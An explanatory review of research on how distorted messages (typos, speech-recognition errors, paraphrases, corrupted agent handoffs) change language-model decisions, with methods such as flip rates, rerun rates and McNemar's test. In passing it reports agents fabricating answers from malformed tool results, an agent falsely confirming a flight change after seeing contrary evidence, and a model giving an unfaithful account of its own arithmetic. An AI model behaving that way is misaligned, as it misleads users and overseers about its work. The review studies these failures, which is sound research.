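# How distorted messages change the decisions of language models, and what their stated reasons reveal

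## What is a distorted message, and when should it change a decision?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text, using patterns it learned from a very large amount of writing. An agent is a language model with software that lets it act, for example by looking up a record, sending an email or placing an order. Some companies run several agents together, each working from what the previous one wrote. In all these roles, the model depends on the messages it receives, and a message can change before it reaches the model. A customer may mistype a word, or a speech recogniser may turn "fifteen" into "fifty". Distortion is any difference between the message the model receives and the message that was sent or should have been sent.

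Researchers who study distorted messages ask whether the distortion changes a model's decision, and whether a reader could tell from the model's stated reasons that it did. Changing the decision is sometimes the right response to a distorted message, which complicates both questions.

Suppose a purchasing agent reads requests from a shop and places orders with a supplier. If the shop manager writes "ship 15 units by Friday", the agent should order 15 units for Friday.

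### From the message sent to the reasons given

The manager's message passes through a channel, such as a keyboard or another agent's summary, and the channel's output is the message received. The agent responds to the message received with a decision, which can be an answer, a choice, a tool call or some other action. It often also produces a rationale, which is any text in which it gives reasons for the decision.

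*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces faults in teams of agents through a similar series of stages: the source of the disturbance, the symptom the receiving agent can observe, the effect on the team's work, and the outcome of the task. It separates these stages because one does not determine the next. Different network faults can produce the same missing message, and some leave no visible mark on any message. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a coordination game, where the transcript contains a public report of each move that can differ from the move the agent originally chose.

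Typing is the most familiar source of distortion. *WaLLM* (2025) describes a question-answering chatbot on WhatsApp with 96 users. Spelling errors appeared in 9% of their free-form queries, and 11% of their questions were ambiguous because of missing context or misspelling. The group was small and mostly wrote in English, so these rates may not hold for other users. Typos also depend on the keyboard layout, so *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) generates artificial typos from the layouts of different languages.

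Speech does more damage to the facts in a message. In *SpeechGym*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same customer-service tasks with the same tools in text and in speech, using Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, an open model that handles audio directly. The model got a value wrong in 32% of the spoken runs, against 2% of the written ones. Typically it picked the right tool and field but entered something it had misheard. In the customer-service conversations behind *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), recognition errors fell mainly on the details an order depends on, such as names, numbers, and web and email addresses. In *SpeakPay* (2026), a speech recogniser adapted to Nepali payment requests still got exactly one number wrong in 25 of 60 test utterances, most often by adding or dropping a zero, as when it turned 5000 into 50000.

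Agents also read the results their tools return. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on logs of real interactions to list what goes wrong with them: failed calls, incomplete results, false facts, misleading content and large amounts of irrelevant material. Truncation can be hard to spot. For example, Zhou and colleagues describe a message that loses required evidence but is still well formed, so the receiving agent carries on.

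Summaries that one agent writes for another can also distort a message. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewing agent that correctly finds that a document must not be sent because a security approval is missing. The handoff note mentions the approval but calls it a formality, and the next agent requests the send. Long chains of summaries make this worse. In tests on six models, *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) traced most of the loss to summaries of summaries, and found that writing each summary from the original record removed it.

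A message can be wrong before anyone sends it. In a hypothetical example from *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". A procurement agent receives the forecast exactly as sent and rushes to buy material for 105,000 units. This is why the definition of distortion has to include the message "as it should have been".

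### Four kinds of distortion

Character noise damages letters or words. A presentation change alters the order or format, or adds something irrelevant, but leaves the relevant content intact. A wording change uses a paraphrase or synonym meant to keep the meaning. Content corruption alters, inverts or removes a fact in the message, or lets it go out of date.

| Kind | What the purchasing agent receives | What it should do |
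|---|---|---|
| Character noise | "shpi 15 untis by Firday" | Order 15 |
| Presentation change | "By Friday, ship 15 units. The car park is closed on Thursday." | Order 15 |
| Wording change | "Please send fifteen units no later than Friday" | Order 15 |
| Content corruption (fact altered) | "ship 50 units by Friday" | Order 50, unless other evidence points to 15 |
| Content corruption (fact removed) | "ship units by Friday" | Find the quantity or ask for it |

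Some messages are harder to classify than the table suggests. A stray keystroke can turn 15 into 155, and a speech recogniser that hears "fifteen" as "fifty" makes the same kind of error as one that garbles "Friday". Once the number changes, the content is corrupt, however trivial the cause. Some paraphrases also corrupt content. "It would be good to have 15 units out by Friday" keeps every fact in the manager's message but drops the instruction. In Sun and colleagues' terms, the information is still available but no longer directs action. Such a message belongs with content corruption even though it looks like a change of wording.

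Experimenters therefore check that a supposedly harmless change is harmless. *perturber* (2026), a catalogue of meaning-preserving edits, includes an exam question that a model answered correctly until "Which" became "hWahc". A separate model had judged the two versions equal in meaning. *The Wording Effect* (2026) describes a problem whose answer is 188 mm under every rewording. When one version rearranged the sentence structure, Microsoft's Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information.

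### When a changed decision is right

*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) uses a distinction from software testing. In an invariance test, the experimenter changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer, such as adding a typo to the manager's message. In a directional expectation test, the change should move the answer in a known direction, as a real change of quantity would.

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, turn the idea into a formal condition. Let *x* stand for the facts that bear on a decision, *n* for any surrounding story, and *M* for the model. If the story is irrelevant under the rules, a stable model satisfies

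$$M(x, n_0) = M(x, n_1)$$

for any two stories $n_0$ and $n_1$. In practice a model can give different answers to the same input, so the comparison is between distributions of answers. One of their cases is a mortgage application with a credit score of 672 where the rules demand 680. The right answer is to deny it, whether the file also contains a harrowing account of housing insecurity or a passage of similar length about a botanical garden. Raise the score to 700 and the right answer is to approve. That last version is a control, and the design needs it: a model that denied every application would pass the other comparison perfectly. Across their tests the models passed this kind of control 82.2% of the time.

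Applied to the shop, the condition covers the first three rows of the table. The request survives, so the order should stay at 15.

It does not cover "ship 50 units by Friday", where the relevant fact itself has changed and the agent has only the changed version. If 50 is an ordinary quantity and nothing else the agent can see contradicts it, ordering 50 is reasonable. The shop still ends up with 35 units too many, but the channel caused the error. An agent that refused every plausible number it could not confirm would be useless for purchasing.

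The judgement can change when the agent has other evidence. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions that this evidence must meet. Suppose the agent can open the shop's stock plan, which lists 15 units. The plan must have at least as much authority on quantities as the message does. It must concern the same shop and product, and this Friday's delivery rather than last month's. It must be independent of the damage. A confirmation generated by software from the corrupted message would also read 50, so it would prove nothing. Finally, the plan and what the agent already knows must together be enough to contradict the message. A note that the shop "usually orders small quantities" would not be enough.

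The timing of contrary evidence also matters. He and colleagues give the example of an airline tool that reports a successful flight change when the booking hasn't changed. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the change went through and only then opens the unchanged booking. In another, it opens the booking first and tells the customer the same thing anyway. Both agents make the same false statement, but only the second had already seen evidence against it. In 44 runs, an agent relied on a planted falsehood and contrary evidence appeared. The evidence arrived before the agent first used the affected fact in 17 of those runs and afterwards in 27. An evaluator who counted all 44 as cases of ignoring the evidence would make that failure look more than two and a half times as common as it was.

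An agent that has good evidence of damage before it decides should notice the damage and act on it. It can check the stock plan, ask the manager, or give the message less weight, for instance because earlier requests sent the same way were wrong. But *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026), a paper on clarifying questions about speech transcripts, includes cases where asking was pointless and some where it did harm. In one harmful case, a recogniser had correctly transcribed "There something like that". The system asked what the speaker had said, received the reply "There's something like that", and changed the transcript to match, which made it wrong.

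The missing number is an easier case to judge, since the gap in "ship units by Friday" is easy to see. The agent should look for the quantity or ask for it, but should not make one up. Reid and colleagues warn that agents given an ambiguous message may invent the missing details. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports similar behavior with tool results. After outright refusals, agents mostly failed honestly. They usually accepted partial or malformed data when they first saw it, and more than a quarter of those runs ended in a fabricated answer.

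In their tests, Wang and colleagues allow only noise that leaves the task solvable, so they can attribute a failure to the agent. A test that changed 15 to 50 and gave the agent no other source for the number would mostly measure the agent's obedience.

### Three kinds of rationale

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. The purchasing agent might write that the request is for 15 units and the supplier needs two days, so it must order by Wednesday. Because a model produces each word from the text so far, the trace can influence the decision that follows, though it may not.

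Other rationales come in the same response as the decision. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), agents in a hunting game return a choice of "stag" or "hare" and a one-sentence reason of at most 12 words. The required format puts the choice first, so the model writes its reason after it has already chosen.

A model may also explain its answer afterward, when someone asks. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Analysis of its internal workings showed that the model used a sort of lookup ("something near 36" plus "something near 60") alongside ordinary addition. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying digits and left out the lookup.

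### Faithful, plausible and correct

That explanation was believable. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls this quality plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people, and distinguishes it from faithfulness, meaning how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the output. Both differ from correctness, which is whether the decision or the facts in the rationale are right.

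Suppose the purchasing agent receives "ship 50 units by Friday", orders 50, and writes, "The message asks for 50 units by Friday." If the number in the message led to the order, this rationale is both faithful and plausible. The decision is still wrong when judged against what the manager wrote, and making the agent more honest about its reasons would not fix that. Now suppose the agent orders the same 50 but writes that demand usually rises before a weekend. A reader might find this rationale more convincing, but it is unfaithful if the weekend played no part in the decision.

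Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four requirements: the stated steps must bear on the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on them, the account must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. They are not quite consistent about soundness. They say it is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason wrongly, but they also list it among conditions they consider jointly necessary. For distorted messages, it is more useful not to require soundness, because an investigator wants a faithful report of the model's reasoning even when its inference is bad.

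"Faithfulness" has two meanings that are easily confused. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness to the input, where the output matches what the user supplied, from faithfulness to the model's own reasoning. An agent that ordered 50 because it was told to, but gave the weekend as its reason, would be faithful to the input but not to its own reasoning.

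Plausibility is much easier to judge than faithfulness, because a reader can do it just by reading the explanation. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results of these tests can vary with the task and the model. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) conjectures that training models on human ratings of their answers could make their explanations less faithful.

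### Four combinations of decision and rationale

There are four possible results, depending on whether the decision changed and whether the rationale names the distortion. A decision counts as changed if it differs from the decision on the clean message by more than decisions vary across repeated runs of that clean message. A rationale names the distortion if it mentions what was different, whether or not the agent recognises it as damage, so "the message asks for 50 units" counts.

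- **Changed, and named.** The agent receives "ship units by Friday", places no order, and writes to the manager that the quantity is missing. This is good behaviour. Ordering 50 and citing the 50 falls under the same heading, with a worse result.
- **Changed, and not named.** The agent receives "shpi 15 untis by Firday" and orders for Monday, explaining that the supplier is busy at the end of the week. If the misspelling caused the delay, the rationale sends anyone investigating it to the wrong place.
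- **Same, and named.** The agent receives "ship 50 units by Friday", finds 15 in the stock plan, orders 15 and reports the mismatch.
- **Same, and not named.** The agent reads straight through the typos, orders 15 and gives the manager's request as its reason. It has left out nothing that affected the order.

A message can be distorted even when the decision doesn't change. Sun and colleagues replayed the same set of weakened handoff notes with and without an added prompt to check for authorisation. The prompt cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. But in 95.3% of the cases the note still didn't convey the restriction, so an agent reading it later without the prompt would have had the same bad information.

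## How can one tell that distortion changed a decision?

The purchasing agent that read "shpi 15 untis by Firday" and ordered for Monday might have done the same with the clean message. To find out, an experimenter runs the case twice, once with the clean message and once with the distorted one, and keeps everything else the same: the model and its settings, the instructions, the tools and what the tools return. This paired design compares each case with itself, which removes differences in difficulty between cases from the result.

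Agents make this harder, since an agent's first step affects what it sees next. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a test for whether a one-line description of a patient changes what a hospital agent does. They fixed the order of the agent's stages, from triage to paperwork, and stored one result for every test the agent could order, so the same blood test always returns the same values. The agent still sees different results if it orders different tests in the two versions of the message. They count that as part of the effect, since it is one way a change in the message can affect the final decision.

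### Flip rate and rerun rate

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the decision differs between the clean and the distorted message. For $N$ cases, where $d_i$ is the decision in case $i$ and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[d_i^{\text{clean}} \neq d_i^{\text{distorted}}\right]$$

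A decision counts as flipped if it differs from the agent's own decision on the clean message, whether or not that decision was right. A flip can therefore be an improvement, or a change from one wrong answer to another.

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a decision can also change when the message doesn't. The rerun rate measures how often that happens:

$$\text{rerun rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[d_i^{\text{clean, run 1}} \neq d_i^{\text{clean, run 2}}\right]$$

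With more than two clean runs, the experimenter averages over every pair of runs.

In a pilot, Bellibatlu and colleagues twice gave their agent the same description of a patient with signs of heart damage. It recommended intensive care only once. They then ran 16 invented cases ten times each. The main model changed its action in 8.7% of the pairs of runs. The rate was 2.2% for intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, where the agent had no criteria to go by. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, so a flip rate of 15% would be striking for the steadiest model but not for the least steady.

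Setting the temperature to 0, which is meant to make the model pick the likeliest word every time, does not always eliminate differences between reruns. At that setting, three of the four models that the team ran on its own machines gave the same answers in all five runs, but a model hosted by an outside provider did not. Rerun noise can be small even in hosted models, though. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three of them on a tool-calling benchmark and found that scores typically differed by about 1 percentage point or less between reruns, compared with 5 to 21 points between versions of the prompt. The only safe course is to measure the rerun rate on the system under test, with the settings it will use.

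Two unmodified runs are too few to establish how many decisions flip on a rerun. *Exact on Paper* (2026) describes an automatic check for whether a change in the software that runs a model causes more flips than reruns do. The check wrongly failed a run with no such change because its baseline came from only two other runs, which happened to differ on just 25 items. Another pair of unmodified runs differed on 62. The paper recommends at least three baseline runs.

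### A worked example

Imagine that the purchasing agent makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions about whether to approve an order, first from clean messages and then from distorted ones.

| | Distorted: right | Distorted: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean: right** | 740 | 60 |
| **Clean: wrong** | 50 | 150 |

Accuracy falls only from 80% to 79%, even though 110 decisions changed, because the 50 gains (wrong answers that became right) offset most of the 60 losses (right answers that became wrong). *TIVS* (2026), a paper on models that read images, shows that the change in accuracy depends on gains minus losses (50 − 60), while the flip rate depends on gains plus losses (50 + 60). The flip rate formula holds only when there are two possible answers. With more than two, some flips go from one wrong answer to another, which is neither a gain nor a loss.

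McNemar's test is the standard way to ask whether the losses outnumber the gains by more than chance would produce. It ignores the 890 cases that came out the same. If the distortion had no overall direction, each of the 110 changed cases would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like 110 tosses of a fair coin. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains, the statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-50)^2}{60+50} \approx 0.9$$

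The usual threshold for significance is 3.84, so the test finds no significant difference. A split of 66 to 44 would have exceeded it. So would 10 losses and no gains, which give the same one-point fall in accuracy but a statistic of 10. McNemar's test can detect a distortion that mostly harms or mostly helps, but not one that does both equally often.

Average accuracy can stay nearly the same even when a distortion changes many individual answers. In *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), which tests models that locate items on a computer screen, changing the screen's visual style flipped 698 of 4,680 predictions. Of these, 378 got worse and 320 got better, and the paper reports no statistically detectable change in accuracy. A plain McNemar's test on those totals gives a statistic of 4.8, which would be significant if the predictions were independent, but they probably aren't, because the totals pool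 several models and kinds of query. *perturber* reports an edit that barely changed any model's average accuracy but changed around fifty of each model's answers.

McNemar's test assumes that cases are independent, which is wrong if all 1,000 cases share one reworded instruction. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, show how often this kind of mistake can cause false alarms. They asked models playing different shoppers whether they would buy a product, using 50 paraphrases of a message about sneakers. They then split the paraphrases into two halves and tested for a difference between them. Both halves described sneakers, so any difference the tests found was a false alarm. Two standard paired tests, the sign test and the Wilcoxon test, should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time. In some set-ups they did so more than 80% of the time, because an odd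 phrasing tends to push many of the simulated shoppers the same way.

To fix this, they treat each paraphrase as one data point. They average the difference over all shoppers for each paraphrase, then randomly flip the signs of those averages many times and count how often this produces a gap at least as large as the observed one. This also means that a limited budget is better spent on testing more paraphrases than on rerunning the same few, and their power tests support this for nearly every model.

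### Why 110 minus 40 is only approximate

Suppose that rerunning the clean messages changes 40 of the 1,000 decisions. Subtracting these from the changes seen with distorted messages gives a reasonable first estimate of about 70 changes due to the distortion, but the algebra shows how this estimate can be wrong.

Take a single order. Let $p_0$ be the chance that the agent approves it after the clean message and $p_1$ the chance after the distorted one. One run of each will disagree if the first approves and the second doesn't, or the other way round, which has probability $p_0(1-p_1) + p_1(1-p_0)$. Two clean runs disagree with probability $r_0 = 2p_0(1-p_0)$, and two distorted runs with probability $r_1 = 2p_1(1-p_1)$. Bellibatlu and colleagues put these together:

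$$P(\text{flip}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(r_0 + r_1) + (p_1 - p_0)^2$$

So the right amount to subtract is the average of the two rerun rates. If the distorted messages make the agent more erratic, so that rerunning them changes 100 decisions, the average is 70 and only 40 flips remain.

Subtracting only the clean rerun rate from the flip rate can hide an effect completely. If the agent approves an order in 60% of clean runs and in every distorted run, a clean and a distorted run disagree 40% of the time (the flip rate), while two clean runs disagree 48% of the time (the clean rerun rate). The difference is −8 percentage points, even though the distortion raised the approval rate from 60% to 100%.

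The remainder also doesn't show how many orders were affected. Seventy extra flips could come from 70 orders on which the distortion reversed the decision outright, or from 700 orders on which the agent used to refuse every time and now approves one time in ten. Small effects are also hard to see this way because the formula squares the shift in the chance of approval. A shift of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected flip rate after accounting for both rerun rates.

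McNemar's test can check whether distortion shifts decisions in one direction overall, using one run per version of each case, provided the cases are independent. An experimenter has to run a particular order several times with each version of the message to say that the distortion changed the decision on that order.

### Flips that average accuracy hides

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) did this on a large scale in *The Illusion of Robustness*. They took up to 500 questions from each of four datasets: MMLU-Pro (exam questions), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Eight models answered every question 20 times on its own and 20 times after a block of meaningless made-up words, about 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Adding a block is a presentation change, and the study used ten different blocks.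 Most models ran with reasoning switched off, and the rest ran at the lowest setting available.

Average accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point in 21 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset. But Zhang and colleagues ran each version 20 times, so they could also estimate how the chance of a correct answer changed on each question. They call the average size of that change, ignoring its direction, "instability", and they also report the average drop among the worst-affected tenth of questions.

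These measures are noisy because twenty runs give only a rough estimate of a model's chance of being right. Some questions will seem to change even if the block does nothing, and picking out the worst tenth favors questions whose scores fell by chance. To estimate this noise, the team drew mock "clean" and "distorted" groups from the clean runs alone, repeated this 1,000 times, and subtracted the average result from the measured values. For GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, accuracy changed by 0.0 points. Observed instability was 6.5%, and subtracting 2.2 points of noise left 4.3%. Among the worst tenth, the correction reduced the drop from 30.7 points to 19.7.

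The largest figures after correcting for noise were 13.6% for instability and a 53.2-point drop on the worst tenth of questions. The instability figure, from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA, is a poor example of a hidden effect because average accuracy rose by 8.5 points, which anyone checking accuracy would have noticed. The 53.2-point drop is a better example. It comes from Mistral Large 3, also on GPQA, where overall accuracy fell by only 3 points, although a tenth of that dataset is just 19 questions. As a check, the team used half the runs to pick the worst questions and the other half to measure the drop, and got 61.7 points with a wide margin of error (40 to 75). Noise matters more for the steadier models. GPT-5.5's worst-tenth drop on Humanity's Last Exam was 16.9 points before correction, and 12.6 of those were noise.

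The questions that changed differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes was zero on average. Within a model, the changes in one half of the runs correlated with those in the other half at 0.60 to 0.87, so they were not just random variation. Questions on which the model was already unsure were somewhat more likely to change, but its uncertainty did not predict whether its answers would get better or worse. An operator therefore can't use one model to identify fragile questions for another.

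Zhang and colleagues' instability figure probably understates the flip rate, which is how often answers change. It averages over the ten blocks, so if one block helps on a question and another hurts, the effects partly cancel. It also scores answers only as right or wrong, so it misses changes from one wrong answer to another. On the other hand, most of the tests used models without reasoning, and asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3% to 1.3%.

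### Agents that repeat themselves, and agents that repeat their mistakes

To tell whether an agent changed its decision, researchers have to define what counts as the same decision. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a free slot in a calendar, and ran each task ten times per model, for a total of 1,140 runs. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models.

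The final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time, so comparing text would count nearly every rerun as a "flip". Tool calls were more consistent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the details the agent entered into them.

Yagubyan then split the combinations of model and task into those with a more stable sequence of tools and those with a less stable one. The agents completed the task correctly in 90.2% of runs in the more stable group and 61.2% in the less stable group. This is a correlation, and some of it may result from how correctness was defined. A run had to call all the required tools to count as correct, so an agent that sometimes skips one scores lower on both stability and correctness. Vague requests also made the sequence of tools less stable, and they may be harder to complete correctly.

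Variation in the details did not predict failure, and Yagubyan regards it as mostly harmless, as when one run enters "Alice" and another "alice". That may be true of reruns, but assuming the same of distorted messages would be dangerous. An agent that orders 50 units instead of 15 has still called the same tool in the same sequence. This was the typical failure in the spoken tests in *SpeechGym*. A flip rate for the purchasing agent therefore has to compare quantities and dates but ignore differences such as capital letters.

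An agent can have a rerun rate of zero, giving the same answer every time, and still be wrong. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a fixed table of gene statistics and asked each to pick 20 genes from a borderline group. Each model returned the same list in all ten runs. Riasat compared the lists with the output of a standard statistical program, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no genes in common. Gemini scored 1.00, GPT-5.2 scored 0.14 and Claude scored 0.00. The study uses a single dataset, so it is weak evidence about which model is better at such work.

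A model can also get the right answer every time and still not be robust. When Riasat asked Gemini for a ranked top 20 in two slightly different ways, it gave almost entirely different lists (a similarity of 0.08). One wording put more weight on statistical significance and the other on effect size, so part of that change may have been a reasonable response to a different request.

### Did the paraphrase keep its meaning?

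Riasat's two wordings show why researchers usually have another model check each paraphrase. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) uses two checks on reworded maths problems. The new text must entail the original, meaning that the original must be true if the new text is. A second model then confirms that the content and the answer are unchanged. The second check is needed because a text can entail the original and still add information. For example, "ship 15 units by Friday at noon" entails "ship 15 units by Friday", but it sets an earlier deadline.

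Automatic paraphrasing can fail when the model doesn't see the whole question. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol received the opening of a survey question without its answer options. It misunderstood the question and wrote five versions that nobody could have answered with the original options. Including the options in the request fixed this. The paper also uses a model to check that the options still make sense as answers to each new version.

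### Are the distortions equally severe?

Paraphrasing a sentence usually changes far more of it than adding a line break, so if paraphrases flip more decisions, the reason could be that they are bigger changes. Zhang and Guo (2026) faced this problem in *AgentDiff*, which compared wording and presentation changes across 68 test conditions. Their paraphrases had an average edit distance of 0.48 from the original, compared with 0.08 for their formatting changes, on a scale where 0 means identical text.

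To compare wording and presentation changes of similar size, the researchers sorted the altered messages in each condition into ten groups by edit distance. They kept equal numbers of the two kinds of change in each group, then compared flip rates. They also repeated the matching with three other measures of severity, based on shared words, similarity of meaning and change in length. The gap in flip rates was 18.9 points before matching by edit distance and 19.7 after, so the size of the edits does not explain it.

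No such measure captures how much an edit matters. Changing "15" to "50" alters two characters, while moving a clause can alter dozens without changing what is ordered. Severity matching is useful for comparing distortions that are all meant to be harmless, but much less useful for content corruption.

Another approach is to compare each change with a matched control. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tests whether details such as a person's name sway a model's judgement. For each change, it also makes 20 random word substitutions of the same length in the same part of the text, and checks whether the original change causes more flips than these substitutions do. *Framing Matters* (2026) uses ordinary paraphrases as the control. Retelling a situation in value-laden terms produced a flip rate 21 percentage points higher than paraphrasing, but telling it more vividly produced no more flips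 than paraphrasing. If vivid retellings had been compared only with reruns, vividness itself might have seemed to change decisions.

Severity also needs to be measured after the text is altered, because a model asked for a heavy paraphrase may produce a light one. Golsefid therefore labels each altered problem by how much of its text changed. The cut-offs for the five severity levels differ between kinds of distortion, so a level-3 typo and a level-3 paraphrase are not equally severe.

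### Does more distortion do more harm?

If typos cause an agent's errors, more typos should cause more errors. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, turn this into a test. They damage text at several levels of severity by dropping words, swapping neighbouring letters and adding typos, and have the model work through the damaged examples five times at each level. Then they fit a straight line,

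$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{noise level} + \text{error}$$

and test whether the slope $\beta_1$ is below zero. The test is one-sided because they have predicted the direction in advance. It uses the order of the levels, which makes it better at picking up a steady decline than a series of separate comparisons with the clean text would be.

GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell significantly on all four text datasets, where it judged the sentiment of reviews and financial news. For tables of numbers, where the noise was random amounts added to the figures, performance fell significantly on only 49 of 138 classification tasks and 5 of 21 numerical prediction tasks.

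Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that on the other tables the model may have relied on shortcuts or memorised associations instead of the figures. A simpler explanation is that the model may have been close to guessing already on some of these tasks, so it had little accuracy to lose. Accuracy on clean data tended to be lower for the classification tasks that showed no decline.

The two authors point out that a negative slope doesn't mean every increase in noise lowers accuracy. For example, accuracies of 90%, 70%, 80% and 60% at four rising noise levels give a negative slope, even though accuracy rises between the second and third levels. A straight line can also miss a sudden failure, so Golsefid reports a "collapse point", the lowest severity at which accuracy drops below 80% of the model's clean score.

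A clear trend in the average may not hold for individual cases. When Zhang and colleagues lengthened their blocks of made-up words from 10 tokens to 10,000, the harm on GPT-5.4's worst-affected questions kept growing, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100 tokens. But for GPT-5.4, the change that the shortest block caused on each question barely correlated (0.08) with the change that the longest block caused. Testing with light distortion would therefore not have shown which of GPT-5.4's answers heavy distortion would change.

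## Which distortions change a model's answers?

When a single model answers a single message, rewording the message seems to change more answers than rearranging it, though how many more is uncertain. Small edits can change a model's judgement calls, but they rarely change its answer when it is applying an explicit rule.

### Wording changes and presentation changes

*AgentDiff* compares these two kinds of distortion directly, using edits that Zhang and Guo matched for severity. It covers ten models: Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B), Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B), Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Seven of the ten have fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and none is among today's strongest models.

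Each model answered questions from GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts from several documents) in two formats. In one, the model wrote out its reasoning before the answer, and in the other, called ReAct, it alternated between reasoning, actions and observations. That makes 60 conditions, and a comparison of different paraphrase writers added eight more.

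Every question had five kinds of altered version. Two changed the wording, by paraphrasing the whole question or by swapping two or three common verbs or adjectives for synonyms. Three changed the presentation, by reordering clauses, adding line breaks and bullet points, or inserting an irrelevant sentence. For each condition, Zhang and Guo averaged the flip rates within each group and subtracted the presentation average from the wording average.

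The gap averaged 19.69 percentage points after severity matching, across 68 conditions with 1,530 original questions and about 11,150 altered versions. It was positive in 64 of the conditions. Random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the gap, because that variation raises the flip rate for both groups.

In 1,800 further runs with Qwen2.5-14B, Zhang and Guo looked at where the reasoning began to differ. Wording changes usually didn't change the agent's first action. From the second step on, though, its written thoughts were 5.6 to 10.5 points less similar to the original ones after a wording change than after a presentation change. Some of that difference may come from the model echoing the new wording. Someone who monitored only the first action would have missed the difference.

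### Did the paraphrases change the questions?

Paraphrases that alter the question are a serious worry. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, wrote the paraphrases and synonym versions, and Qwen2.5-7B checked that they still led to the same answer. Fixed rules produced the presentation changes, and a separate check confirmed that numbers, units and question words remained. The wording changes therefore had more opportunities to go wrong. If the paraphraser dropped "each" from "three boxes of 12 pens each" and the checker missed it, a model that gave a different total would count as unstable.

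The study's own audits don't settle the matter. In one, MiMo-V2.5-Pro reviewed 1,486 decisions that Qwen2.5-7B had judged. Their agreement was 0.50, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Under MiMo's judgements, the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 conditions, and chance would give about 18. The test is noisy because each condition had only about 41 decisions. It also included presentation changes that Qwen had never screened for meaning, so it seems to have checked whether two answers were the same rather than whether two questions were.

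Another audit varied the model that wrote the paraphrases and compared the resulting gaps across eight conditions. Paraphrases by Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-14B produced large gaps in much the same conditions (a correlation of 0.79). The correlation between Qwen2.5-3B and MiMo was only 0.34, which can't be distinguished from zero with so few conditions. The size of the gap in a given condition may therefore depend on which model wrote the paraphrases.

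The average also depends heavily on one family of models. Without the Qwen models, the gap falls to 11.1 points over 48 conditions, so the 20 Qwen conditions must average about 40 points and supply about three-fifths of the total effect. The same family was also used to write and check the paraphrases.

Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. One altered version of each kind for 1,530 questions would make at most 7,650 versions, not the reported 11,150. A separate analysis of 28 of the original conditions finds a positive gap in only 14, which doesn't fit with the reported 64 out of 68. In that analysis, the gap averaged 13.0 points for capable models on easier tasks. It averaged −1.6 for weaker models and competition mathematics, perhaps because a struggling model changes its answer after almost any edit.

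Zhang and Guo then tested this pattern on Qwen2.5-14B, which they had kept out of the main study, using 200 questions per condition instead of 20 to 50. In the four conditions where they expected a clear gap, the gap averaged 1.1 points. They count this as support because three of the four gaps were positive, but the average is close to zero, and it is the best-sampled measurement in the paper.

Wording changes probably flip more answers than presentation changes for some models. But 11 points is a safer estimate than 19.69 for the models in this study, and either figure could be different for a new model.

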